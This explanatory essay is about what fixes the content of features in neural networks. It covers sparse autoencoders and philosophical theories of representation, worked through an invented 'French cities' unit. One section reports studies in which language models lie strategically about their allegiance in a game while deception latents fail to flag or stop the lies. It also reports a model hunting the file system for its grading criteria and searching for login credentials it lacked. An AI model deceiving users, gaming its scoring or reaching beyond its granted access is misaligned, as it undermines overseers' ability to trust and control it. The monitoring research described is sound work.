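# What Fixes the Content of a Learned Feature in a Neural Network

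## Features, circuits and the question of what they mean

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by examining its internal parts. Engineers specify how a network learns but not what each part should do, so a trained network consists of millions or billions of unlabeled numbers, and researchers have to label the parts themselves. They report, for example, that one part of an image classifier detects curves, or that one part of a language model stands for the Golden Gate Bridge and another for deception. Such reports can presumably be mistaken, but it is unclear what would make them wrong.

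### The parts of a network

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a series of stages called layers. The first list represents the input, such as a picture or a sentence split into short pieces (tokens). Each layer consists of neurons. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer and, in a common design, replaces a negative result with zero. The number it passes on is its activation, and people say that the neuron "fires" when its activation is high. Training sets the weights. In a language model, the last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and a higher score makes the model more likely to produce that token next.

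Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe features in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Its early layers contain detectors for edges and curves, and its later layers contain detectors for wheels and floppy ears. One early neuron fires on arcs in a particular orientation with a radius of about 60 pixels. When the researchers rotated the picture, the neuron's activation fell and the neuron for the next orientation began to fire.

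The activations of a layer with d neurons form a list of d numbers, which we can treat as a point in a d-dimensional space called the layer's activation space. A direction in that space gives each neuron a fixed weight, and its value is the weighted sum of the neurons' activations. For example, if a direction has weights of 0.6 for the first neuron, 0.8 for the second and 0 for the rest, and the first two neurons have activations of 2 and 1, its value is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. A single neuron is the special case in which all the other neurons have a weight of 0. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) cite a direction in language models that researchers can use to steer a model towards or away from refusing a request.

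Researchers turned to directions because many neurons are hard to label with a single concept. A polysemantic neuron responds to inputs that seem unrelated. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of one that fires on city names, date formats and programming-language tokens, and InceptionV1 has a neuron for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. One proposed reason is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by having concepts share neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) offers a simple case in which three colours are stored in a two-dimensional space. Suppose each colour is an arrow of length 1, the arrows are 120 degrees apart, and the network represents red with an activation of 1 along the red arrow. A readout along red then returns 1, while readouts along green and blue return −0.5, which the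 usual cut-off at zero turns into 0. If red and green occur together, however, the readouts for both drop to 0.5, so sharing works well only when few concepts are present at once.

Olah and colleagues found a clean car detector in one layer of InceptionV1 and found that the next layer spreads the car signal over neurons that mainly detect dogs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes superposition from polysemantic neurons. A two-neuron layer has enough dimensions to represent two concepts without superposition, but if the concepts' directions run diagonally between the two axes, both neurons will respond to both concepts.

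If concepts do lie along many overlapping directions, someone has to find those directions, and the standard tool is the sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that researchers train to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is a latent. In symbols,

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

where x is the list of activations, b is a constant, dᵢ is the direction that belongs to latent i, and fᵢ(x), which is never negative, is how strongly that latent fires. Training minimises the squared error of the copy plus a penalty on the total activity of the latents, so that most of them stay at zero on any given input. A latent therefore has two sides: one set of weights decides when it fires, and another, dᵢ, decides what it adds back.

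In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three such dictionaries on activations from halfway through Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million latents. In all three, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. One latent fired on both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the researchers had trained the dictionary only on text.

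A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections that researchers think produces a particular behaviour. "Unit" here means any part someone has chosen to interpret, whether a neuron, a direction, a latent or a group of these. For example, the car neuron in InceptionV1 takes input from detectors for windows in the upper part of its field of view and for wheels in the lower part. These detectors, the car neuron and the weights between them form a circuit for detecting cars.

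### Vehicle and content

Papers in this field usually call what they find "features", but they use the word both for parts of the network and for things the network detects. The philosopher Iwan Williams collected examples in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (2024). In *Zoom In*, features "are connected by weights", which places them inside the network, but neurons also recognise "dog related features, including heads", which belong to dogs. A 2022 paper on superposition by Elhage and colleagues mostly uses the word for things in the picture, such as the colour red or a dog's snout, though it also counts curve detectors, which are parts of the network.

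Williams's remedy is to distinguish, as philosophers of mind have long done, between the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal thing that does the representing, and its content, which is what it represents. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. In Claude 3 Sonnet, if the usual reading is right, a certain latent is the vehicle and the bridge is the content. Researchers can then ask where in a network the vehicles are and what form they take, and separately what they represent. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the second kind of question, whether a language model represents causal facts about things in the world or only the grammar and distribution of words. The word "feature" is still usable if it names the pair, a vehicle together with the content that someone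 ascribes to it.

Published definitions of a feature differ in how much they assume about its content. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define a feature as a subspace of a representation and leave whether it means anything to further evidence. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) likewise uses the word for a unit in a sparse autoencoder and leaves its relation to human concepts open. Barez and colleagues are much stricter, requiring a feature's activation to predict the presence or expression of a concept and to be causally relevant to it. So whether "we found a deception feature" is a substantial claim about meaning or only a claim about geometry depends on the definition a paper uses.

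A commenter on Williams's post thought it was harder to keep in mind a different distinction, between things that count as features because of their local statistics and things that count as features because of their effect on the entire computation. The following case involves this distinction.

### An invented unit

A hypothetical unit in a language model, tidier than real ones, fires on "Paris", "Lyon" and "Marseille". When it fires, it raises the probability that the next word will be "France". One interpreter describes it as "French cities" and another as "the word France is coming". "Places in France" would fit the same observations.

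More data will settle some of this disagreement. If the unit doesn't fire on "Normandy" or "the Loire", "places in France" looks too broad. If it also doesn't fire on "Burgundy is a region of", where "France" is the obvious next word and no city is mentioned, the second interpreter has to explain why a signal for "France" misses so many occasions for it. But if every test showed that the unit fires on French cities and nothing else, and that its only effect is to make "France" more likely, the two interpreters would agree on every measurement and still disagree about the content. The first would point to what activates the unit. The second would point to its effect on the rest of the network and conclude that it works as a prediction of "France", though an inconsistent one. More measurements of the same kind would not resolve this, because the interpreters disagree about which measurements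 show what the content is.

Some labels in use describe a unit's effect on the model's output. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of units and their labels, lists a unit in the small language model Qwen3-1.7B as "say Texas". The unit raises the score of "Texas" most (by 68.5), followed by "Houston" (52.5) and "Dallas" (49.75), and lowers the scores of "Lithuania" and "Helsinki". Because it also promotes "Houston" and "Dallas", it might instead be a unit for Texan things in general.

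The Golden Gate Bridge latent has the same problem. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the latent's sensitivity to the bridge does not yet show that it is about the bridge in the way our concept is. Evidence about the latent's effects helps. When Templeton and colleagues set it to ten times its normal maximum, the model wrote that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The inputs that activate this latent and the outputs it produces both concern the bridge, so the label is reasonable, whereas the French unit's inputs and effects do not match in this way.

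What would make one of the two interpreters right? Williams and colleagues ask whether content depends on a vehicle's relation to inputs, to outputs, to training examples or to other vehicles. Add the interpreters themselves, and there are six candidate answers:

- The unit's causes: it represents whatever reliably makes it fire, which favours French cities.
- Its effects: it represents whatever makes sense of what the network does with it, which favours the coming word.
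- Its place in the network: its connections to other units fix its content, so a sister unit for German cities would be evidence for the first interpreter.
- Its training history: it represents whatever it was responding to when training shaped and preserved it.
- The best overall interpretation: it represents whatever the most successful reading of the whole network, by stated standards, assigns to it.
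- The agreement of interpreters: it represents whatever competent interpreters converge on, and where they fail to converge there is nothing to be right about.

A feature's causes, effects, connections and history are facts about the network that hold whether or not anyone observes them, while agreement is a fact about the people or machines that write the descriptions. Interpretationism, the view that content is whatever the best interpretation says it is, draws on both, because interpreters supply the standards and the network's behaviour determines which interpretation meets them. Philosophers have debated most of these options for animal minds, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) extends the debate to machine learning, including Jerry Fodor's argument that causes alone cannot fix content.

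### Relying on a label

Researchers hope to detect a model that deceives its users by monitoring its internal units. A unit labelled "deception" seems like the one to monitor, so it matters how the unit got that label. Usually a language model reads the texts on which the unit fires most strongly and writes a short description, and researchers then check whether the description predicts firing on new texts. Joshi and colleagues point out that success in this check does not confirm the unit's causal role. The check tests what activates the unit, whereas somebody worried about deception wants to know what the model will do. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) therefore treats automatic labels as hypotheses and tests them with fresh examples, altered prompts and interventions.

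In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used latents with labels of this kind to try to detect and prevent lying, with poor results. They built a game in which a model secretly leads one faction and can win by lying about its allegiance. All 38 models tested lied at least once. Yet in Gemma Scope, a public set of sparse autoencoders, latents with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" did not activate in most of the lies, and only one for "secrecy in interactions" activated reliably. The team then tried more than 100 deception-related latents in Llama 3.3 70B. Turning them down, even to the minimum, did not stop the lying, although turning down a latent for bananas did keep bananas out of the text. These results are preliminary, with between 2 and 30 trials per model. DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that the labels may be inaccurate,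 or that strategic deception is spread over computations that no single latent captures. Another possibility is that the labels are accurate but the latents represent deception as a subject of conversation. When Templeton and colleagues reported deception latents of their own, they had warned that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things.

In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), a safety report on the model, Anthropic describes flagging training transcripts in which chosen latents fired unusually strongly. A "strategic manipulation" latent led the company to an episode in which the model searched the file system for information on how its task would be scored, and eventually found the grading criteria. But the company also had to discard groups of transcripts in which a latent had fired only because the model was reading about the concept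 or writing fiction about it.

Anthropic adjusted a latent for "unsafe and risky code" in an episode where the model was searching for login credentials it did not have. Turning the latent down made the model search less and pursue its task by ordinary means. Turning it up also reduced the searching, because the model more often called the task unsafe and refused to continue. Anthropic's explanation is that the latent encodes both the risky act and a negative connotation of it, and that the connotation has the stronger effect at high strength. An engineer who took the label to mean "the model is about to do something risky" would have expected turning the latent up to increase the searching.

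## What could make one description of a feature correct

Philosophers expect a theory of content, which is an account of what fixes content, to pick out one content where several would fit the same observations. They also expect it to leave room for error, because a state that could never be wrong about cities would hardly be representing them. To test theories on both counts, suppose that the hypothetical French unit fires on "Geneva" as well as on "Paris", "Lyon" and "Marseille", and that the model then tends to continue "Geneva is a city in" with "France". Most people would say that the unit stands for French cities and that its firing on "Geneva" is an error. But someone could also say that it stands for "French cities and Geneva" and that there is no error. The interpreter who reads it as "the word France is coming" would call the firing a bad forecast, not a mistake about geography.

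### Causes and information

Causal theories start from the idea that a state of the brain means dogs because dogs cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces the current debate to a 1977 paper by Dennis Stampe. Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) then put information in the place of bare causation: smoke carries information about fire, and a thermometer about temperature. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses the standard measure, mutual information:

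I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

H(X), the entropy of X, is the average surprise at learning the value of X, and H(X | Y) is the average surprise that remains once Y is known. If X and Y are independent, the two quantities are equal and the mutual information is zero.

Suppose that of 1,000 mentions of cities, 500 are French, 20 are Geneva and 480 are elsewhere. Whether a given mention is French is as uncertain as a fair coin toss, so it has 1 bit of entropy. A unit that fired only on the French cities would remove all of that uncertainty. Our flawed unit fires on Geneva too, 520 times in all, and carries about 0.88 bits about whether the city is French. But it carries all the information there is, very nearly 1 bit, about whether the city is "French or Geneva". So if a unit's content were whatever it carries most information about, this unit would stand for "French city or Geneva", and firing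 on Geneva would no longer count as a mistake.

Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem in 1984. A theory on which a fox in poor light can trigger the "dog" state must explain why the state means "dog", wrongly applied to the fox, and not "dog or fox", correctly applied. Dretske's notion of information can't explain this by itself. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that a signal in Dretske's sense carries the information that something is the case only if it is the case, so a theory that simply equated content with such information would rule out misrepresentation. Dretske therefore added an appeal to function, which the next group of theories develops.

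Others tried to repair the causal theory itself. Stampe suggested counting only the causes that operate in normal conditions, just as twelve rings mean that a tree is twelve years old if the weather was normal. For a language model, normal conditions might be ordinary text of the kind it learned from, so gibberish designed to trigger the unit wouldn't count. But "Geneva" also occurs in ordinary text, so it would still count. Even if only French cities made the unit fire in normal conditions, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises a further difficulty, which is to explain why the unit would mean "French city" rather than "French city in normal conditions". Fodor proposed instead that foxes trigger the "dog" state only because dogs do, and not the other way round. Similarly, "Geneva" would trigger the unit only because "Lyon" and the other French cities do, perhaps because all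 these names appear near words associated with French speakers. One could investigate this claim by retraining a network on altered text. Philosophers have not generally accepted any of these repairs.

We must also decide how far back along the causal chain to look. A dog causes the brain's "dog" state through an image on the retina, and that image causes the state just as reliably. Lyon is likewise connected to the unit through the word "Lyon", which is all that reaches a model that has only ever processed text. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) illustrated this with an octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable, learns to imitate one of the speakers, and sends plausible replies about coconuts without ever having come across one. One answer is that the unit's firing correlates with the word and the word correlates with the thing. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences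 ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, finds a serious obstacle to this answer, since people constantly write about things that are absent, past, false or fictional. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* argues that if representing is a matter of carrying information, nothing special stops a language model from representing the world. Both interpreters of the French unit can set this dispute aside if they agree to mean "mention of a French city".

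### Function and training

Teleosemantic theories, developed by Ruth Millikan, David Papineau and Karen Neander, tie content to what a state is for. When a fly passes, a frog's visual system fires and its tongue shoots out. The system also fires when an experimenter throws a small pellet. On this view, the frog is wrong about the pellet because the mechanism survived by helping the frog's ancestors eat flies, and pellets contributed nothing to that. The mistake depends on this history, so it is still a mistake however often pellets trigger the state.

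Teleosemanticists disagree about which part of the history matters. Neander looks to the mechanism that produces the state and concludes that the frog represents something small, dark and moving, because the mechanism evolved to respond to such things. Millikan looks to the mechanisms that use the state and concludes that the frog represents food, because those mechanisms help the frog only if the thing is food. Our two interpreters disagree in much the same way. The layers that feed the French unit respond to names of cities, while the layers that receive its signal raise the score of "France", which helps only if "France" is the next word.

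What takes the place of natural selection in a neural network? Training doesn't breed many variants and keep the best. After each batch of text it calculates how a small change in every weight would affect the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicted, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. Consider a weight w that carries a signal x into a neuron with activation a. Whenever the neuron is active, the chain rule gives

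change in w = −η · (∂L/∂a) · x

where L is the loss and η a small constant. The factor x depends on the input. The factor ∂L/∂a depends on what the rest of the network does with the neuron, since it measures how the loss would change if the neuron fired a little more. So training strengthens the unit's response to "Lyon" to the extent that raising "France" after "Lyon" pays off. On "Geneva", where the text usually continues with something else, the same formula weakens the response. If the unit still fires there, it does so in spite of its training, and a teleosemanticist can call that an error.

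The formula doesn't settle whether the feature means "French city" or "France is coming", because it includes both factors. One can say that training shaped the unit to respond to French cities, which the inputs had in common, or to anticipate "France", because doing so lowered the loss. Fodor raised the same objection about the frog. If nearly every small dark moving thing in its evolutionary history was a fly, then selection favored catching flies and catching small dark moving things alike.

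The analogy with evolution also leaves questions open. Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) helps by allowing learning as well as evolution to give a system its functions. On Shea's account, a component represents what it carries information about if that information helps to explain how the system performs a task, and if selection or learning has stabilised the performance. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, notes that tasks are easier to specify for trained networks than for animals, because engineers write the objective down. But developers usually train a language model in several stages with different objectives, and users then put a few examples in the prompt to make it do tasks nobody optimised it for. It is unclear whether learning from such examples stabilises anything, or whether the retirement of commercially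 unsuccessful models counts as selection.

Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule copy of a man that lightning produces by accident in a swamp. Under classical teleosemantics, its states have no content because they have no history. The equivalent for a network would be a file of randomly generated weights that happened to match a trained model exactly. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Shea accepts that Swampman has no settled content at first but holds that it would acquire some by interacting with the world and learning from the results. Nearly all interpretability experiments examine the finished weights. If history matters, two networks that no such experiment could tell apart might still differ in what their units represent.

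*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) adds that teleosemantics explains a state's content only when later parts of the system already use that state in an organised way. It wasn't meant to explain how such a system comes about. At the start of training, the later layers don't yet use the French unit's signal in an organised way, so their use of it can't settle its content. If content appears at some point during training, we can't use the theory to determine when.

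### Structure

A map represents a country because distances between points on the paper correspond to distances between towns. Structural theories, which Robert Cummins, Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie defended, apply this idea to the mind. On these theories, a set of internal vehicles represents a set of things if relations among the vehicles preserve the pattern of relations among the things. The two sets of relations can be of different kinds. Williams gives the example of place cells in the rat's brain, each of which fires when the rat is in a certain spot. Cells for neighbouring spots have strong excitatory connections, so connection strength corresponds to nearness, and some models of route planning suggest that the rat uses this to find the shortest way to a goal.

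Researchers have found correspondences of this sort in language models. Abdou and colleagues (2021) gave three models colour names and compared the activations with a standard three-dimensional colour space. Similar colours tended to produce similar activations, and the match was modest but statistically significant. Gurnee and Tegmark found dimensions in other models along which events are arranged in chronological order.

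Correspondence alone is not enough to establish which description is correct, because the same activations can correspond to several properties. Suppose a model's activations for Paris, Lyon and Marseille lie in that order along a line. This order matches the cities' order from north to south, from coolest to warmest, and along the railway to the coast, so it doesn't show which of these the model represents. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) proved that larger models have more accidental correlations between activations and target properties. When they corrected for this, much of the alignment that others had reported between different models disappeared, although some local alignment remained.

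Almost all structuralists therefore require that the system exploit the correspondence, meaning that it performs some task and its success depends on how good the correspondence is. Williams argues that, given this requirement, we must rule out two rival explanations before inferring that a text-only model represents colours or dates. The match may be a coincidence, or the activations may mirror a second structure, such as patterns in how people use words, that happens to resemble the structure of the world and explains the model's behaviour more directly.

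A structural theory gives no content to a single unit on its own, so the French unit would need counterparts for German and Italian cities, and the relations between these units would have to match the relations between the countries. But the words "France", "Germany" and "Italy" are related to one another in similar ways in text, so the units could match the words instead. The structuralist then has to ask which of the two structures explains the model's success, and that is again a question about use.

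### Conceptual role

According to role theories, associated with Gilbert Harman and Ned Block, a state gets its content from the inferences it takes part in. For example, a thought is about bachelors because it leads to "unmarried". Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) and Ellie Pavlick (2023) suggest this as a natural framework for language models, whose units mostly affect one another and have little direct contact with anything else. The French unit's role is rather limited, because its only effect is to promote "France". If it also promoted "euro", "French" and "Macron" in suitable contexts, the case for "French city" would be much stronger, since predicting the word "France" doesn't require promoting "euro".

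Role theories face two well-known difficulties. The first is that a web of inferences could be complete without any connection to the world. Role theorists therefore either add a causal theory to supply reference, as Pavlick does, or extend the roles beyond the system to include the things it represents. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière suggest instead that the task must involve the world, and that the later stages of training give models such tasks. The second difficulty is holism. If every connection contributes to a unit's content, then one more step of training changes the content of every unit, and no two networks represent the same thing. Role theorists can reply that similar roles give similar contents, but they then have to explain how similar the roles must be.

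### Harding's three criteria

Harding takes three conditions that most of these theories share in some form and turns each into an experiment, without choosing between the theories. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

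To test whether activations carry information about a property, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the property from the activations. The probe's average loss on fresh examples is an upper bound on how uncertain the property remains once the activations are known. If the property has an entropy of 1 bit and a probe reaches a loss of 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about it.

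Testing whether a model uses a property requires intervening on its activations. Researchers alter them so that probes for that property become less certain while probes for other properties give nearly the same answers, then check whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% and "are" at 1%. If erasing information about singular and plural changes both to 50%, the model was using that information. If it leads to "was" at 99%, the output has got worse in a way unrelated to number, and the intervention has probably disturbed something else.

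To test for misrepresentation, researchers correct an error. Harding imagines a model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If that is the reason, an intervention that makes the probes classify the word as a noun, and changes little else, should raise the probability the model assigns to "grammatical".

These tests handle the Geneva case rather well. If we move the activations so that the probes read "not a French city", "Switzerland" should gain on "France" in the output. The description "French cities" predicts this because it counts the firing on "Geneva" as an error. The description "French cities and Geneva" counts that firing as correct, yet erasing the information improves the output. Appealing to a task therefore lets us distinguish the two descriptions, which we could not do with information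 alone.

They are less able to distinguish "French city" from "France is coming". Erasing either would hurt the model on "Lyon is a city in", and correcting either would help it on "Geneva is a city in". The two readings differ on a text such as "She moved to Paris in the", where the city is French but the next word is not "France". The unit fires, "France" becomes a little more likely, and the prediction gets slightly worse. An interpreter who reads the unit as a forecast will count this as misrepresentation, while one who reads it as "French city" will say that the unit is right but the information is irrelevant to this prediction. Harding allows for such inputs, but researchers have to identify in advance the inputs on which a property should matter, and the two interpreters would choose different ones.

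In practice no one can train every possible probe or hold every other property constant, so support for a claim about content comes in degrees. Harding accepts that how much support is enough depends on what one wants to explain. She also stipulates the task, and presents the criteria as building blocks for a theory rather than as a theory.

Yetman proposes a similar list without tying representation to success. Someone who always holds a map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost, but the map still represents Toronto. On this account, the map must play a causal part in robust behaviour related to what it represents. This condition also limits what the map represents. The map carries information about the ink available at the printing works, but it doesn't represent the ink supply because nobody uses that information to navigate. By the same reasoning, a developer who retrained a model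 to give wrong answers in geography might leave the content of its French unit intact.

### Interpreters

In the accounts so far, which description is correct depends mostly on facts about the network, and the interpreter chooses only a task, a list of relevant inputs and a threshold. A different tradition gives the interpreter the central role.

In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist among speakers of an unknown language who say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The linguist writes down "rabbit", but "undetached part of a rabbit" and "brief stage in the life of a rabbit" also fit, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts and its present stage. Further questions help only if the linguist can already translate words such as "same", and changing those translations can make any of the candidates fit. Quine concluded that incompatible manuals of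 translation could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, and that there would then be no fact about which manual is right. He didn't think that examining the speakers' brains would settle the question. Inspecting every weight in a network may not settle it either, since the two interpreters of the French unit disagree even though they accept all the same measurements.

Davidson was more hopeful. In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), the interpreter starts out knowing only which sentences a speaker holds true in which circumstances, and has to work out the speaker's meanings and beliefs together. The interpreter can do this only by assuming that the speaker is mostly right and mostly consistent, which philosophers call the principle of charity. Applied to the French unit alone, charity gives a bad result, "French cities and Geneva", because on that reading the unit never errs. But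 Davidson meant the principle for whole systems. If the unit is right about Geneva, then the later layers are wrong to predict "France" from its signal, so the longer description has only moved the error. Davidson accepted that more than one interpretation would still fit, and compared the choice between them to the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Perhaps "French city", with a rule that such cities predict "France", differs only in this way from "France is coming", with a note on which occasions the unit misses.

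Daniel Dennett's "Real Patterns" (1991) explains how a reading can be objective. Dennett argued that a pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data shorter than a complete list, whether or not anybody has found that description. A complete list of the strings on which the French unit fires would have thousands of entries, but "French cities, and by mistake Geneva" predicts nearly all of them. Dropping Geneva would make the description even shorter, with a few more wrong predictions. Dennett allowed that two people might balance brevity and accuracy differently, find different patterns, and both be right about the data. This view and Davidson's are the main models for interpretationism about networks.

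### Three claims about agreement

People who say that a unit's interpreters agree may be assuming that agreement fixes the unit's content, that ideal interpreters would converge on that content, or that agreement is evidence of it.

Agreement among users does not fix what a unit represents in the way it fixes what a sign means. The comparison with signs is the best case for the agreement view. The mark "%" means percent and a red octagon means stop because people have arranged things that way, and a network is also an artefact, whose units come without labels. But a stop sign stops cars only because drivers know the convention, whereas the French unit promotes "France" whether or not anyone has labelled it. If agreement fixed content, replacing the annotators could change what a unit represents without changing anything in the network. A label that everyone accepted also could not be wrong,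 so DeLeeuw and colleagues would have had no reason to wonder whether the "deception" latents that did not activate during most lies were mislabelled. The view also leads to a regress, because the annotators' judgements have content too, and something other than further annotators has to fix it.

The claim that ideal interpreters would converge avoids most of these problems. Ideal interpreters have all the evidence, unlimited time and good standards, so every actual interpreter might be wrong, and new evidence can always overturn a label. But it is hard to say what the interpreters add. If they would converge because a unit's causes, uses and history allow only one reading, then those facts fix the content and the interpreters merely find it. If the facts allow several readings, nothing guarantees convergence, and researchers have found circuits for which several interpretations pass every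 test. A defender can reply that the content is then whatever the best readings have in common, which for the French unit might be only some connection between French cities and "France".

Interpretationism is closest to this second claim, but it takes the correct reading to be the one that best meets certain standards, whether or not interpreters converge on it. The standards are how well the reading predicts the network's behaviour, how simple it is, and how well it fits with readings of the other units. If a thousand annotators preferred "European travel" but one person's "French cities" predicted the firing better, "French cities" would be correct. The serious objection concerns where the standards come from. Someone who gives simplicity more weight than accuracy may favour a different reading, and it is hard to see what in the network would show that this weighting was wrong.

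The most modest claim about agreement between labellers is that it is evidence of content, which is compatible with every theory in this section. If three labellers are each wrong about a fifth of the units and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong about the same unit only 0.8% of the time, so their agreement is strong evidence. If they err because they all saw the same misleading examples, they may be wrong together 20% of the time, and the second and third labels add no evidence. Language models that learned from similar text and label units from the same short list of top examples are probably closer to the second case. Experiments can measure how much interpreters agree, but even if they agreed perfectly, we would still need a theory of content to say what their agreement is evidence of.

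### One explanation or many

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a network contains an explanation of its own behaviour, which interpreters can find. In their view, a network that generalises to new cases has picked up some structure from its training data, and its computations over that structure are the reason for its outputs. They call the ideal account of these computations the "ur-explanation". A researcher's explanation is "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts at each layer match the network's own. This is stricter than predicting the right output, since a lookup table and a procedure for carrying digits may both give correct sums, but at most one of them describes how a particular network adds.

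An appendix to the longer version of *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that there is something for an explanation to be faithful to. It adapts Hilary Putnam's argument that it would be a miracle if our scientific theories predicted so well and were nowhere near the truth. Likewise, the appendix argues, it would be a miracle if networks predicted new data so well and their activations corresponded to nothing in the world. It then applies the argument to the interpreter's explanation of the network. If that explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and the activations pass Harding's tests, it would be a miracle if the explanation weren't roughly the network's own. The appendix concludes that features are real and that the ur-explanation is unique.

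The argument is a good reason to think that successful networks track some real structure, but it doesn't show that only one description of a feature is correct. In the invented case, "French city" and "France is coming" predict the same activations. It is no miracle that both succeed, because "France" often follows the names of French cities. According to the appendix, the statistical tests in use may also be much too weak to show explanatory faithfulness.

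Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's existing concepts and purpose. A safety guarantee, for example, needs more precision than a rough attempt at steering. Anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder has also already assumed that features are sparse and lie along directions. There could still be a single ur-explanation that people describe differently, as different maps can show the same landscape. But "the best description of this unit" is incomplete until someone says what the description is for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also raise the possibility of "alien concepts", which matter to the model's computation but which humans cannot grasp. If a unit represented such a concept, nobody could write its correct description, and any label would be at best an approximation. They say the field depends on the conjecture that humans can understand most of what matters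 in a network.

Williams and colleagues reject the assumption that there is one true way to divide a network into parts. They compare this to biology, where ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules are all studied and none is the correct level. A division is good if it helps people understand, predict and control the network, and different purposes may call for different divisions. Larger sparse autoencoders often split one latent into several narrower ones, and on this view the split needn't be a failure to find the network's real features, though researchers tend to treat it as one. This pluralism seems well founded for choosing vehicles, since a coarse latent for "places in France" and a fine one for "French cities" can both be genuine. It doesn't settle the dispute over the French unit, where the vehicle is the same and only the content is in question, because two descriptions of a single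 unit may still contradict each other.

One can also be a pluralist about theories of content. *From the Transformer to a Formal Semantics of Coordinated Transformations* (2026) sets out a formal way of interpreting the vectors in a language model. It leaves open whether causes, functions, environment or history justify the interpretation, and allows that different parts of it may need different justifications. Millikan went further and argued that some simple signals have two contents at once. A bee's dance both reports where the nectar is and directs the other bees to go there. If the French unit works in this way, it reports a French city and directs the later layers towards "France", so both interpreters can be right. However, every unit has causes and effects, so a theory that always counted both would give every unit two contents. To keep the claim from being trivial, one would have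 to show, for each content separately, that training preserved the unit because of it.

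## Choosing which part of the network to interpret

The two interpreters of the French unit disagreed about its content but agreed on which unit they were describing. With a real network, someone has to choose the unit first, and the choice affects what there is to describe. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay from the interpretability research company Goodfire, gives an example. In one language model, the activations for a group of words lie along a curve, ordered by how well the words rhyme with "-ore", with "door" at one end, "car" further along, and "wire" at the other end. The essay also lists the 23 sparse autoencoder latents that reconstruct this curve. Their automatic labels include words beginning with "Port", the word "Corporate" in titles and headings, and the sides of triangles, and none of them mentions rhyme. Someone who takes the curve as the unit will say it represents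 how words end, while someone who takes a single latent may say it represents words beginning with "Port".

### Neurons, directions, latents and regions

Neurons are the easiest units to obtain, because the architecture supplies them. Each neuron also has its own cut-off at zero, which makes it a distinct part of the network's computation. But a language model's layers communicate through the residual stream, a list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to, and to a first approximation no position in that list is special. Many neurons are also polysemantic. To check whether their latents simply matched individual neurons, Templeton and colleagues compared a random sample of latents with every neuron in the earlier layers. For 82% of the sampled latents, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. The neurons they inspected were also harder to interpret than the latents. Some researchers nonetheless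 returned to neurons in 2026.

Researchers who already have a concept in mind can look for its direction. For truthfulness, for example, they can average the activations on some true statements and subtract the average on similar false ones. Distributed alignment search instead learns directions such that swapping their values between two inputs changes the output as swapping the concept should. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compared ways of locating the variables that a model uses in a task. Distributed alignment search did best, and sparse autoencoder latents did no better than neurons. But such methods find only what someone thought to look for, and they need well-chosen examples. If the true statements were more familiar than the false ones, the direction might track familiarity.

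Sparse autoencoders are attractive mainly because they don't need a list of concepts in advance. But each latent contributes only a single direction to the reconstruction, and some concepts don't fit on a line. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circle for calculations such as finding the day two days after Saturday. If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, a direction pointing at Wednesday has a value of 1 on Wednesday, 0.62 on Tuesday and Thursday, and −0.90 on Saturday and Sunday. Someone interpreting this direction alone might reasonably call it "midweek". But the content of the whole plane is the day of the week, and going forward two days is a rotation of about 103 degrees.

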